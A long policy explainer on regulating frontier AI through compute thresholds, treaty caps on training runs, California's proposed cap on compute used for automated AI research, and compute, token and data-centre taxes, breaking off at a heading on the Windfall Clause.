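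A model isn't necessarily safe just because better ones exist, though. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a training run of 10^25 operations in three years would produce a model roughly as capable as a run of 2.7 x 10^26 produces today. Every threshold in the federal proposals would cover the larger run now. Whether the law should still cover models with that ability in 2029 depends on how dangerous they turn out to be and what defences exist by then, and nobody can write either into a bill in 2026. An official who could raise or lower the thresholds could deal with this, but the FRONTIER Act allows only increases and Anthropic's draft appears to leave little room for rulemaking.

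### Regulating companies instead of models

Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, discussed in June 2026 how to regulate AI without compute thresholds. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had proposed one such approach, regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead of the models themselves. They point out that American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their products change too quickly for rules about each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect definitions based on training compute to go out of date, and think that even an agency with the power to update them would struggle to do so.

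Ball and Ramakrishnan made their argument more than a year before Anthropic's disclosure, but it fits the disclosure well. A company-based law would impose the same duties on Anthropic whether a model took 9 x 10^25 or 1.1 x 10^26 operations to train. It could also address dangers that training compute doesn't measure. They note that powerful systems increasingly combine several models with other software, and that these systems' abilities depend partly on the computing power used to run them.

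Such a law still needs a way to identify the companies. A test based only on spending $1 billion a year on AI research could cover a carmaker whose only AI work is self-driving software. Adding a low compute threshold for general-purpose models would exclude that carmaker, and Anthropic's framework combines the two conditions in roughly this way.

As in California, the FRONTIER Act would still not cover a small company with an unusually efficient and dangerous model. The European Commission could designate such a model individually, but the summary of the act from Trahan's office mentions no equivalent power. A regulator that can only raise its thresholds could not bring the model under the law.

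## Proposals to cap compute

The laws and bills described so far use compute to decide which developers must report, run tests or hire auditors. Some researchers and officials want to limit compute itself. Several draft international agreements would ban all training runs above a set number of operations. California officials have suggested capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI systems doing AI research.

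### Treaty limits from 10^24 to 10^27

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the strictest proposals. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million.

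Companies could keep running the models they already have, but they couldn't train a new one with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 x 10^24 operations) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 x 10^24). They could still train a model with as much compute as Phi-4 (8.4 x 10^23) if the authorities approved. Phi-4 scores about the same as GPT-4 on Epoch's index, so even this ban would allow fairly capable models.

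Other drafts set the limit higher. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests an initial ceiling of 10^25. Two of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) ban training only above 10^27: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The table adds an earlier proposal by Miotti and shows how long 10,000 H100s would take to reach each limit at the speed Meta achieved.

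| Proposal | Approval or licence above | Ban above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | A lower threshold, with no figure | 10^24 | 3 days |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^22 | 10^24 | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | None | 10^25 | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 | 8 years |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 | 8 years |

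### Why the bans differ by a factor of 1,000

These authors all want to prevent AI that people can't control, but none of them knows how much compute it would take to build. Scher and colleagues therefore set a low limit, because they think one that turned out too high could be fatal. They also expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a training run of 10^24 operations would then produce a better model than it does today.

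The factor of 1,000 exaggerates the disagreement because it compares only the bans. The two proposals with a ban at 10^27 would also require developers to get a licence at 10^25. If the licensing authority refused every application, the effective limit would be only ten times the one Scher and colleagues want, but if it approved most of them, developers could carry on much as they do now.

Miotti's ban in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's ban both apply above 10^27 operations, but Miotti's is much tighter in practice because it comes with a lower limit on speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would also ban computing clusters faster than 10^19 operations per second. A cluster running at that limit would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations, and could perform only about 1.6 x 10^26 in six months. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so a cluster could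 perform 10^27 operations in under four months.

Authors also disagree about whether to ban models of a size that companies have already built, and Miotti has taken both positions. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) recommended a ban at 10^24 FLOP, which it described as roughly the size of ChatGPT. GPT-4, released that March, had used about 20 times as much. In April 2025, *A Narrow Path* proposed a limit of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimated 4.6 x 10^26 used to train Grok 3, the largest known run at the time.

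A likely explanation for the increase is that governments would find it much harder to agree on a ban that put new versions of popular products out of reach. Better algorithms can't explain it, since they are a reason to lower the limit. In 2023 Miotti wanted an international body to keep updating the limit, partly because algorithms improve.

### Policing a low limit

A low limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but it is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a data centre with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A data centre with 1,000 chips is harder to identify because its cooling units are like those on hospitals and supermarkets. It could perform 10^24 operations in about a month, but would need almost 80 years for 10^27. Their satellite estimate rests on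 a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls.

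Algorithmic progress would undermine even this. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. To keep the same ability out of reach, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would soon have to monitor people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equivalent to almost two years of progress at the assumed rate.

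Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more capable general models. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute alone lets AI keep improving through better algorithms. That argument is sound, but a research ban makes the treaty much harder to enforce, because new ideas don't show up in satellite images or electricity bills. They think enforcement is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research, though this becomes less reassuring as AI systems take over more of the work.

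### California's cap on AI doing AI research

As Wiblin describes them, California's November 2026 recommendations would require companies to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. The Governor of California presents this as a way to limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Public accounts of the plan give no percentage for the cap.

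A threshold on each model misses most of this activity. Suppose a company trains five models with 8 x 10^25 operations each, and uses another 10^27 for AI agents that write code and run small experiments to find better training methods. None of the five is a frontier model under SB 53. The EU's count would cover the five models but not the experiments. A quarterly report would show that 71% of the company's compute went to automated research.

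This could be a better early warning than any single model's total. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. But a share doesn't show how capable a company's models are or how much computing power it has. A company that uses 5% of its two million chips for automated research is using ten times as many as one that uses half of its 20,000. California would still need some measure of size or ability to decide which companies should report.

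The cap may be left out when the bill is drafted. Wiblin notes that Governor-elect Becerra omitted it when listing the proposals he welcomed. Companies might also challenge the new rules in court, for instance by arguing that California was regulating activity outside its borders.

### How the accounting could work

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a detailed method for this kind of reporting. The method would count all research that makes models more capable, whether people or AI systems do it. California's proposed cap is narrower, but a regulator could use the same records for both.

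Each company would log every job its chips run, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. It would classify each job as research and development, customer use, internal use, or monitoring. Depending on the category, it would also record the model, the code and data, or the number of tokens. Because chips differ in speed, the company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours.

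The company would then use AI classifiers and human reviewers to decide which jobs contributed to capabilities, and estimate how much of its hardware sat idle. It would publish the resulting percentages, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, and later move it to a document with stronger penalties for false statements, such as the company's financial reports.

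In one example, a company with no compute limit uses 66% of its compute for capabilities, which seems to consist of 64% for research and development and 2% for customer use that later feeds into training. Another 19% serves customers, 4% runs classifiers that monitor for misuse, 4% goes to other research, and 7% is idle. With a limit, capabilities research falls to 20% and the share serving customers rises to 51%.

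A company with a million H100s has 336 million chip-hours every two weeks. Capabilities research would get about 222 million of them without the 20% limit and 67 million with it. At the speed Meta achieved, 67 million chip-hours is almost exactly 10^26 operations, which is SB 53's threshold for a single model. The limit would slow the company's capabilities research considerably but not stop it.

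### What counts as capabilities research

All these percentages depend on a definition that nobody has made precise. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. That clearly includes training stronger models, testing new algorithms, producing training data, and running AI agents that help with any of these. They admit that many cases are borderline.

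Training a model to stop inventing facts makes it safer but also more useful for long research tasks, so the work would count towards the 20%. A narrower definition would encourage companies to relabel their research as safety work. The broad definition is harder to abuse, but it makes safety research with commercial value compete with ordinary product development for the same limited compute.

To discourage relabelling, companies would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the other category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, 30 draws would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelling from a description written by the company.

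*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a rule that avoids the need to define safety research. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on work whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company could use the 25% for capabilities research, but its rivals would get the results for free. This rule is easier to audit, but it could make dangerous findings public if the exceptions were too narrow. It would also be much stricter than the 20% limit, because it leaves only 5% for everything else.

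### Cost, secrecy and China

The treaty proposals would require far greater sacrifices than a limit on research. Scher and colleagues accept that theirs would give up useful AI, hurt the industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these sacrifices. People who think the chance is much smaller, or that a treaty would do little to reduce it, have no reason to accept them.

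A cap on a share of compute costs a company less because it keeps all its chips and can sell more computing time on them. In Dean and Larsen's example, the compute used to serve customers grows 2.7-fold. This would help a company that has been turning customers away. But if every large developer did the same, prices would probably fall, and each would have fewer new products to sell the following year.

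Companies will also object that detailed logs reveal their research plans and their customers' data. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, the log would omit transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid storing them, and the public would see mainly percentages, methods and the sampled descriptions. Rivals would still learn how hard each company was pushing its research. That is partly an advantage, since a company may be more willing to slow down if it can see that others have. The problem is more serious under the treaties, because foreign inspectors would be inside the data centres.

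The objection about China is the hardest to answer for any limit that applies only to American companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a partial limit on American companies' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. Losing a large share of compute therefore sets a developer back less than it seems.

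Going from 66% to 20% cuts research compute 3.3-fold. By a rough calculation, that would delay progress by about as long as the American lead, which ChinaTalk puts at six to seven months. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the combined gain is 15-fold a year and the delay is about five months. If compute grows only 2.6-fold a year, as total chip capacity recently has, the delay is about seven months. The calculation leaves out the slower discovery of new algorithms, which would add to the delay.

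Under a cap, the United States would keep a clear lead only if Chinese companies slowed down too. There is good reason to expect this because, as Lifland and colleagues point out, Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work at all, about twice the current gap. But nobody has tested how quickly Chinese companies would progress on their own with less to copy.

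### A share and a total as algorithms improve

A cap on a share of compute stays effective for longer than a cap on total compute if the aim is to slow research, but for less time if the aim is to prevent a particular capability.

A limit on the size of training runs stops slowing developers once they can make progress with smaller runs. A ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP would not have affected most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A 20% cap on the share of a company's compute used for experiments would keep restricting the company even as its algorithms became more efficient, because it could always use more chips for experiments.

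However, a cap on the share of a company's compute used for research loosens faster as a limit on ability than a fixed cap on training runs does. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a training run at the fixed limit would be worth 27 times as much after three years. Under a share cap, the permitted compute also grows as the company adds chips. If its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, 20% of it would equal the original 66% after about 15 months. After three years, growth in chips and algorithms together would make that 20% worth more than 400 times as much research compute as at the start. Better AI researchers would increase this further by getting more useful work from each chip-hour.

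A regulator could tighten the percentage to compensate. Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure the abilities of the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the required shares based on the results. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly suggest lowering a compute limit on training runs whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. Either rule would require ability tests that are hard to game and a regulator that could act within months.

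Lifland and colleagues also describe a limit that does not require setting a compute figure. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. This limit would move with the frontier automatically. Auditors would need to check training dates and which models research teams were using, rather than classify every chip-hour. The rule would not stop people from doing the research themselves or limit how many chips they used.

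## Taxes on computing power

Unlike a cap, a tax lets a company use as much computing power as it will pay for. *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, a critique from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, divides supporters of such a tax into two camps. One wants to slow automation by making it more expensive. The other expects AI to shrink the wages that governments depend on for revenue, and wants another source. These aims conflict because a tax that discourages companies from using AI leaves less AI use to tax.

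### Why a falling labour share threatens revenue

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* puts it at about two thirds. When a company replaces an employee with software, the wage disappears along with the taxes on it. The company's owners may earn more, but the top federal rate on dividends and long-term gains is 20%, compared with 37% on wages.

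Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood are economists, and Korinek is also an unpaid adviser to Anthropic. Their technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), calculates the most that a tax on labour could raise:

highest labour-tax revenue as a share of output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labour's, and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when taxes on their pay rise. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the ceiling is 50% of output when labour earns two thirds of all income. If labour's share fell to 29%, the ceiling would be 25%, roughly what American governments now collect from all taxes combined. At a labour share of 10%, it would be below 10%.

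Nobody is near this ceiling, since reaching it at a labour share of two thirds would require a 75% tax on wages. The more immediate problem is that, if tax rates stay the same, labour-tax revenue shrinks relative to the economy as labour's share falls.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, disputes that AI threatens tax revenue. ITIF calculates that labour's share, now about 57%, would have to drop five percentage points in a single year for tax revenue to fall. It has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. But ITIF measures revenue in dollars, while Korinek and Lockwood measure it relative to output. They accept that AI could increase output so much that total wages rise even as labour's share collapses. In that case, revenue would still fall behind a government's pension and health costs if those costs grew with the economy.

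Projections of AI's effect on public budgets differ. Gordon and Patel's Tax Policy Center article, *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, describes a study in which AI improves the federal budget in every scenario. It cuts projected debt three decades from now by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP, with the largest cut when workers lose their jobs and the gains go to a wealthy few. RAND's results for a 10% loss of employment are less favourable. If the displaced workers find no other work, labour taxes fall by 1.5 percentage points of GDP, and business taxes recover only 0.2 points of that, even if AI companies charge monopoly prices. RAND chose its scenarios as extremes, so they show how bad a jobs shock could be rather than what is likely.

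### Chips, tokens and final users

A government can tax the stock of computing hardware, for instance through a yearly charge on each chip a company owns, or the flow of its use, for instance through a charge on each token a model generates. Korinek and Lockwood treat a stock tax as a tax on capital, which discourages companies from building data centres. They compare it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". A flow tax can work like an ordinary sales tax, but only if it falls on the people who consume the result.

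If someone uses a $20-a-month chatbot subscription to plan holidays, that is final consumption, and a 10% tax costs them $2 a month. If a law firm uses the same subscription to draft contracts, the chatbot is an input to the firm's services, and Korinek and Lockwood would exempt it. Countries with a value-added tax (VAT) already have a way to do this, because businesses can normally reclaim the VAT on their purchases.

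A training run is always an input to a later product, not something people consume. By this reasoning, a levy on training operations has the same drawback as a tax on chips, even though it taxes a flow.

Korinek and Lockwood's advice depends on how far AI has changed the economy. As long as people still consume most of what the economy produces, even if few earn wages, governments should rely mainly on consumption taxes. These could include taxes on AI services sold to consumers. A government that couldn't raise enough from consumption, for example because of evasion, could fall back on a chip tax.

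Taxing chips becomes much more attractive if AI systems come to control most capital and reinvest nearly everything, so that little reaches people as wages or consumption. In the paper's simplest model of that world, the best tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. The best rate is about 11% in a variant where growth is fast and people are less willing to postpone consumption. Both figures come from models of a hypothetical economy, so they are of little use for setting a tax on data centres in 2027.

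### What the current proposals tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from water fees for data centres to a wealth tax. The table shows the main American proposals to tax computing itself or the data centres that supply it. None of these proposals taxes training alone. Most of the details come from Leddy's August 2026 round-up, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

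| Proposal | What it taxes | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Andrea Salinas, H.R. 10102 | Electricity used by data centres above 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
| Sen. Elizabeth Warren | Electricity used by data centres | None |
| Tom Steyer | Large-scale corporate use of AI | "A fraction of a cent" per unit of data |
| Rep. Greg Casar, H.R. 10044 | Tokens | Tied to the unemployment rate |
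| Sen. Ron Wyden | Revenue of data centres | A low single-digit percentage |
| Sens. Mark Warner and Ron Wyden | Data-centre equipment, by ending its immediate tax write-off | No separate rate |

*Why We Need to Tax AI* (Warren, 2026) calls for an excise tax on data centres' energy use, with bigger centres paying more. It gives no rate, but Salinas's bill gives an idea of the scale. An H100 uses about one kilowatt, so a charge of one cent per kilowatt-hour adds about one cent to each chip-hour, or 0.5% for a chip that rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations, which takes 69 million chip-hours, would owe about $700,000. The tax would have to be around 20 cents per kilowatt-hour to add 10% to the rental cost.

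Steyer, a billionaire who ran for governor of California in 2026, proposed a token tax. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had raised the idea in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *This California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI Tokens*. Steyer's campaign told Bloomberg that the tax would fall on companies, not consumers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Korinek and Lockwood advise the exact opposite. Taxing companies is easier to win voters' support for, but it taxes the uses that the two economists most want to protect.

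The "fraction of a cent" would have to be extremely small. At the price and efficiency assumed for training, a million tokens from a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would cost about ten cents in chip time. The true cost is probably several times higher, because serving customers is usually less efficient than training. A tax of a hundredth of a cent per token would come to $100 per million tokens, hundreds of times the cost of the computing. A tax of about a millionth of a cent per token would add 10% to the ten-cent figure.

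Ending the immediate write-off would amount to a small tax on chips. A profitable company that buys $100 million of chips can now deduct the whole amount in the first year, which saves it $21 million at the federal tax rate of 21%. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save it the same $21 million, but later. At 5% interest, the delay would cost the company about $1.9 million, equivalent to a tax of about 2% on the chips.

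Steyer lost the governor's race to Xavier Becerra. Steyer's campaign had complained in *Tom Steyer Unveils “A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era” Plan* that Becerra had no plan to tax AI companies. The federal bills, like the FRONTIER Act, are close to lapsing, but their sponsors could reintroduce them with better prospects, since Democrats have won back the House and Senate, as Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* notes.

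### Why economists object to taxing inputs

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, a government should tax final goods rather than the inputs used to make them. Taxing inputs leads companies to produce wastefully.

If an insurer can process a batch of claims with either $90 of computing or $100 of labour, it will choose computing. A 20% tax on computing raises that price to $108, so the insurer uses labour instead. The government collects nothing from the tax, and the work takes $100 of resources instead of $90. A tax on insurance policies would raise money whichever method the insurer used, and the insurer would still choose computing.

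Someone who wants to protect jobs may welcome this outcome. The $10 is then the price of having people do the work, and it should be compared with the cost of helping the same people through retraining or direct payments.

Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, applies the theorem to AI. Computing is becoming an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and much else, so a tax on it raises costs in all of them. Albrecht compares this to a 10% tariff on car parts that turns into a 30% tax on the finished car. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because if computing makes up 5% of a drug company's costs, a 10% tax on computing adds 0.5% to those costs. The effect would be much bigger only if the government taxed the same work more than once. This could happen with a tax on tokens, since one AI service often buys tokens from another and then charges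 its own customers for tokens.

Albrecht also doubts that anyone can write a workable definition. A law would have to distinguish a chip that trains a language model from one that draws a video game. Companies would relabel their computing to escape a narrow definition, while a broad one would cover everything with a processor. Tokens are also hard to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a think tank, asked Bloomberg how anyone would identify one token when people can divide and rearrange digital data endlessly. Developers already divide text differently, so a company whose tokens were twice as long would owe half as much tax for the same text. Electricity is much easier to define, though a meter can't distinguish AI from other uses.

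### When taxing computing can still make sense

The theorem assumes that a government can tax final goods as it likes. The United States has no federal VAT, and a new consumption tax would be unpopular. Korinek and Lockwood's fallback may therefore be more relevant there than in Europe. The blogger Bayesian Investor, whose proposal Albrecht was attacking, makes a narrower version of this argument in *Compute Tax* (2026). The blogger agrees that a compute tax is inefficient and defends it only for an emergency in which better taxes already raise nearly all they can and government debt threatens to grow out of control.

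The theorem also does not cover harm to third parties. If a data centre raises its neighbours' electricity bills by $5 million a year, charging the operator $5 million makes it take that cost into account. Korinek and Lockwood do not analyse such corrective taxes, but *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) catalogues AI harms that might justify taxes designed for each case. Warren's energy tax fits this reasoning fairly well, because one of her complaints is that data centres raise household bills. A charge per operation is poorly suited to the danger from a model that can help someone build a weapon, because the charge is the same for operations that train a harmless model.

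Albrecht replies that computing may also benefit third parties. If each new use of AI teaches other companies something, the right policy could be a subsidy. Albrecht doesn't press the point and is wary of such claims in either direction. Reason makes a similar point, that computing isn't a vice like smoking. Both are fair replies to a tax on all computing, but they don't rebut the case for charging a data centre for a specific, measurable cost.

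Untaxed profits are another exception. The theorem holds only if there are no profits above the normal return on investment, or if the government taxes them away. If a chip maker earns monopoly profits that the government can't otherwise tax, a tax on chips might capture some of them. Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax such profits directly, since this doesn't discourage investment. But they find that if a government can't distinguish these profits from normal returns and can't raise consumption taxes further, the best tax on both together is higher than the best tax on normal returns alone.

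The present tax system also isn't neutral. Employers owe payroll tax of about 7.65 cents on each dollar of wages, up to a limit for the Social Security part, but no such tax on software. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel cites an estimate that the effective tax rate is about 25% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software. Michel doubts the estimate, and critics have found flaws in its method. But if the gap is close to that large, some companies already automate work that people could do more cheaply before tax, and a modest compute tax could reduce waste.

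Albrecht, like the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, would fix that imbalance before creating a new tax. This is the cleaner solution, but it would require a large change in business taxes. RAND estimates that replacing the employer's payroll tax with a tax on profits would roughly double the effective tax rate on business income.

A compute tax might also steer research. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz which finds that, when redistributing income is costly, taxing technology that replaces workers can push companies towards technology that helps workers. The effect fades once labour has lost most of its value, which would be a reason to tax early and stop later. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a related result, in which taxing AI rather than traditional capital may become optimal once office workers are worse off in the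 labour market than manual workers.

These exceptions all depend on facts that nobody knows well yet, such as how many jobs AI will replace. Reason therefore argues that it is too soon to redesign the tax code. That is a good argument against a large permanent tax, but a weaker one against a small charge that a legislature could repeal, or against learning how to measure the tax base before governments need the money.

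### How much a levy would raise

A 10% levy on a training run that costs $140 million raises $14 million. To raise $10 billion a year at the same rate, a government would have to tax $100 billion of spending, or about 714 such runs. Epoch AI's median forecast is that a total of only 235 models will exceed 10^26 training operations by the start of 2030. Some of those models will far exceed that threshold, but a levy on final training runs alone would still probably raise well under $10 billion a year, so the tax would have to cover experiments and inference too.

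Taxing only consumers, as Korinek and Lockwood prefer, would also give the tax a narrow base. At $20 a month, consumer spending would reach $100 billion a year only with about 417 million subscribers, more than the population of the United States. Salinas's electricity tax has a broader base and should raise $1.76 billion a year. Raising $10 billion from it would require a rate of 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, if data centres' electricity use stayed the same.

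Ten billion dollars is also small compared with the tax revenue that AI might erode. The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026. The government would have to tax $1.8 trillion of computing at 10% to replace a tenth of that. Albrecht quotes Korinek as telling the *Wall Street Journal* that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money" without making a significant difference.

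These sums leave out how companies would react to the tax. Gordon and Patel point out that companies will react, and that this puts the two camps of supporters at odds. In the simple example below, companies would spend $100 billion on computing without a tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces that spending by $1 billion.

| Tax rate | Taxed spending | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 billion | $9 billion |
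| 50% | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| 80% | $20 billion | $16 billion |

The 10% tax barely slows AI and raises a modest sum. The 80% tax slows it drastically but raises less than the 50% tax. The real response to a compute tax could be much weaker or stronger, and nobody has measured it. A government that mainly wants to slow automation, as the economist Simon Johnson has suggested, can accept low revenue as a sign of success, but it shouldn't then count on the tax to fund support for workers who are displaced anyway.

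Gordon and Patel add that the base of a tax on training shrinks as training becomes more efficient. This is true for a given level of capability. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the developer of an equally capable model would owe a ninth as much after two years under a levy per operation. So far, though, developers have used such efficiency gains to train stronger models. The base would shrink only if they stopped doing so or shifted their spending from training to something the levy doesn't cover.

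### How a levy ages

The law could set the 10% levy on a $140 million run of 10^26 operations either as 10% of the computing cost or as 14 cents per 10^18 operations. Both come to $14 million at first, but as chips get cheaper, the percentage levy on a run of that size falls and the per-operation levy stays the same. The table assumes that chip performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year.

| Years after the law | Cost of 10^26 operations | Levy at 14 cents per 10^18 operations | That levy as a share of cost | Levy at 10% of cost |
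|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 million | $14 million | 10% | $14 million |
| 1 | $94 million | $14 million | 15% | $9.4 million |
| 3 | $42 million | $14 million | 33% | $4.2 million |
| 5 | $19 million | $14 million | 73% | $1.9 million |

After three years, the fixed levy equals 33% of the cost of computing, without any vote to increase it. Before the end of the sixth year, it exceeds that cost. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, and a fixed levy becomes a larger share of each company's computing costs. The levy also penalises developers who cut costs in other ways. A run with 8-bit numbers costs about half as much, so the levy would start at 20% of its cost.

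The percentage levy stays at 10% but collects less from each run of a given size, though its total revenue can still grow. If companies performed 2.6 times as many operations each year as the year before, in line with the recent growth in chip capacity, they would perform nearly 18 times as many after three years, and revenue from the fixed levy would grow by the same factor. Their spending, and so the revenue from the percentage levy, would grow about fivefold. A finance ministry might therefore prefer the fixed levy, until companies moved their computing elsewhere to escape the rising burden.

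A percentage levy is calculated from a price, which is easy to establish when a start-up rents chips from a cloud company. Google and other developers that run their own data centres pay no rent, so the tax authority would have to estimate what the computing was worth, and the company would have an incentive to argue for a low figure. Taxing chips when a company buys them avoids this problem because the invoice shows the price.

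A legislature could instead keep a charge per operation and lower it every year. To stay at 10% of cost in this example, the charge would have to fall by about a third each year. Chip prices don't fall that smoothly, so an official would need to reset the rate from market data. Casar's token tax adjusts automatically, but to changes in unemployment rather than prices. If the price of tokens halved while unemployment stayed the same, the tax would double as a share of the price.

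As chips do more work per kilowatt-hour, the electricity tax on each operation falls, so unlike a charge per operation, it can't come to exceed the cost of computing. Inflation also erodes a rate fixed in cents. The tax gives companies a reason to replace old, power-hungry chips, which helps the grid but means that revenue doesn't keep pace with the growth of AI.

### Relocation and who pays

ITIF argues that an American compute tax would move AI investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide. Companies are already looking for sites in Brazil and Mexico, and the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to be a data-centre hub. Albrecht adds Canada to the list. Training is the easiest part to move, because customers don't care where a developer trained a model. Inference is somewhat harder to move, because a nearby data centre responds faster.

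Whether a tax makes companies move their computing abroad depends largely on its size. An electricity charge that adds 0.5% to the cost of computing is unlikely to make them move to Brazil, since power prices already differ by more than that between American states, but a charge that has risen to 33% might. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who opposes blocking data centres, expects companies to build them in the United States even without their current subsidies, because demand is so strong. That suggests they could also absorb a small tax.

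A tax on sales avoids much of the problem. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing AI where customers use it rather than where companies host the models. The tax on an American customer's tokens would then be the same whether the chips were in Texas or Abu Dhabi. Foreign sellers would have to register and pay, as many already do for VAT on digital services. A business could still avoid the tax by moving its own AI work to a foreign subsidiary and bringing home only the results. Exempting businesses would remove that incentive, but also most of the revenue that Steyer wanted.

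The company that pays a tax on computing power doesn't necessarily bear the cost. In the short run, the number of chips is nearly fixed and their owners already charge what customers will pay, so the owners would absorb much of a new tax. Over several years, investors would build fewer data centres until the return after tax was attractive again, and computing would become more expensive. Large cloud companies rent chips to thousands of smaller companies, which would end up paying part of the tax through higher rents, even though Warren wants it to fall on companies that can afford it.

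Albrecht thinks much of the tax burden would fall on workers. Investors can take their money elsewhere, which leaves workers with less equipment, so they produce less and earn less. This is the standard result for taxes on mobile capital, and it is convincing where AI makes employees more productive. Where AI replaces them, less AI could mean higher wages. The same tax could therefore help a translator whose employer was about to switch to a chatbot and hurt an engineer who uses one all day.

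Wyden's revenue tax carries a different risk because it applies regardless of profit. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that, together with existing taxes, it could take more than 100% of a data centre's profits in some parts of the country. At a rate of 3%, a data centre with a 30% profit margin would lose a tenth of its profit, while one with a 3% margin would lose all of it and have to raise its prices or close.

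## Public claims on AI profits and shares

A company owes a tax on computing power, such as Wyden's tax on data-centre revenue, even when it loses money. Other proposals apply only once AI companies earn very large profits, or give the public shares in companies that expect to earn them. The mildest of these is a voluntary promise, while a Senate bill from June 2026 would give the US government half of every large AI company.

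### The Windfall Clause

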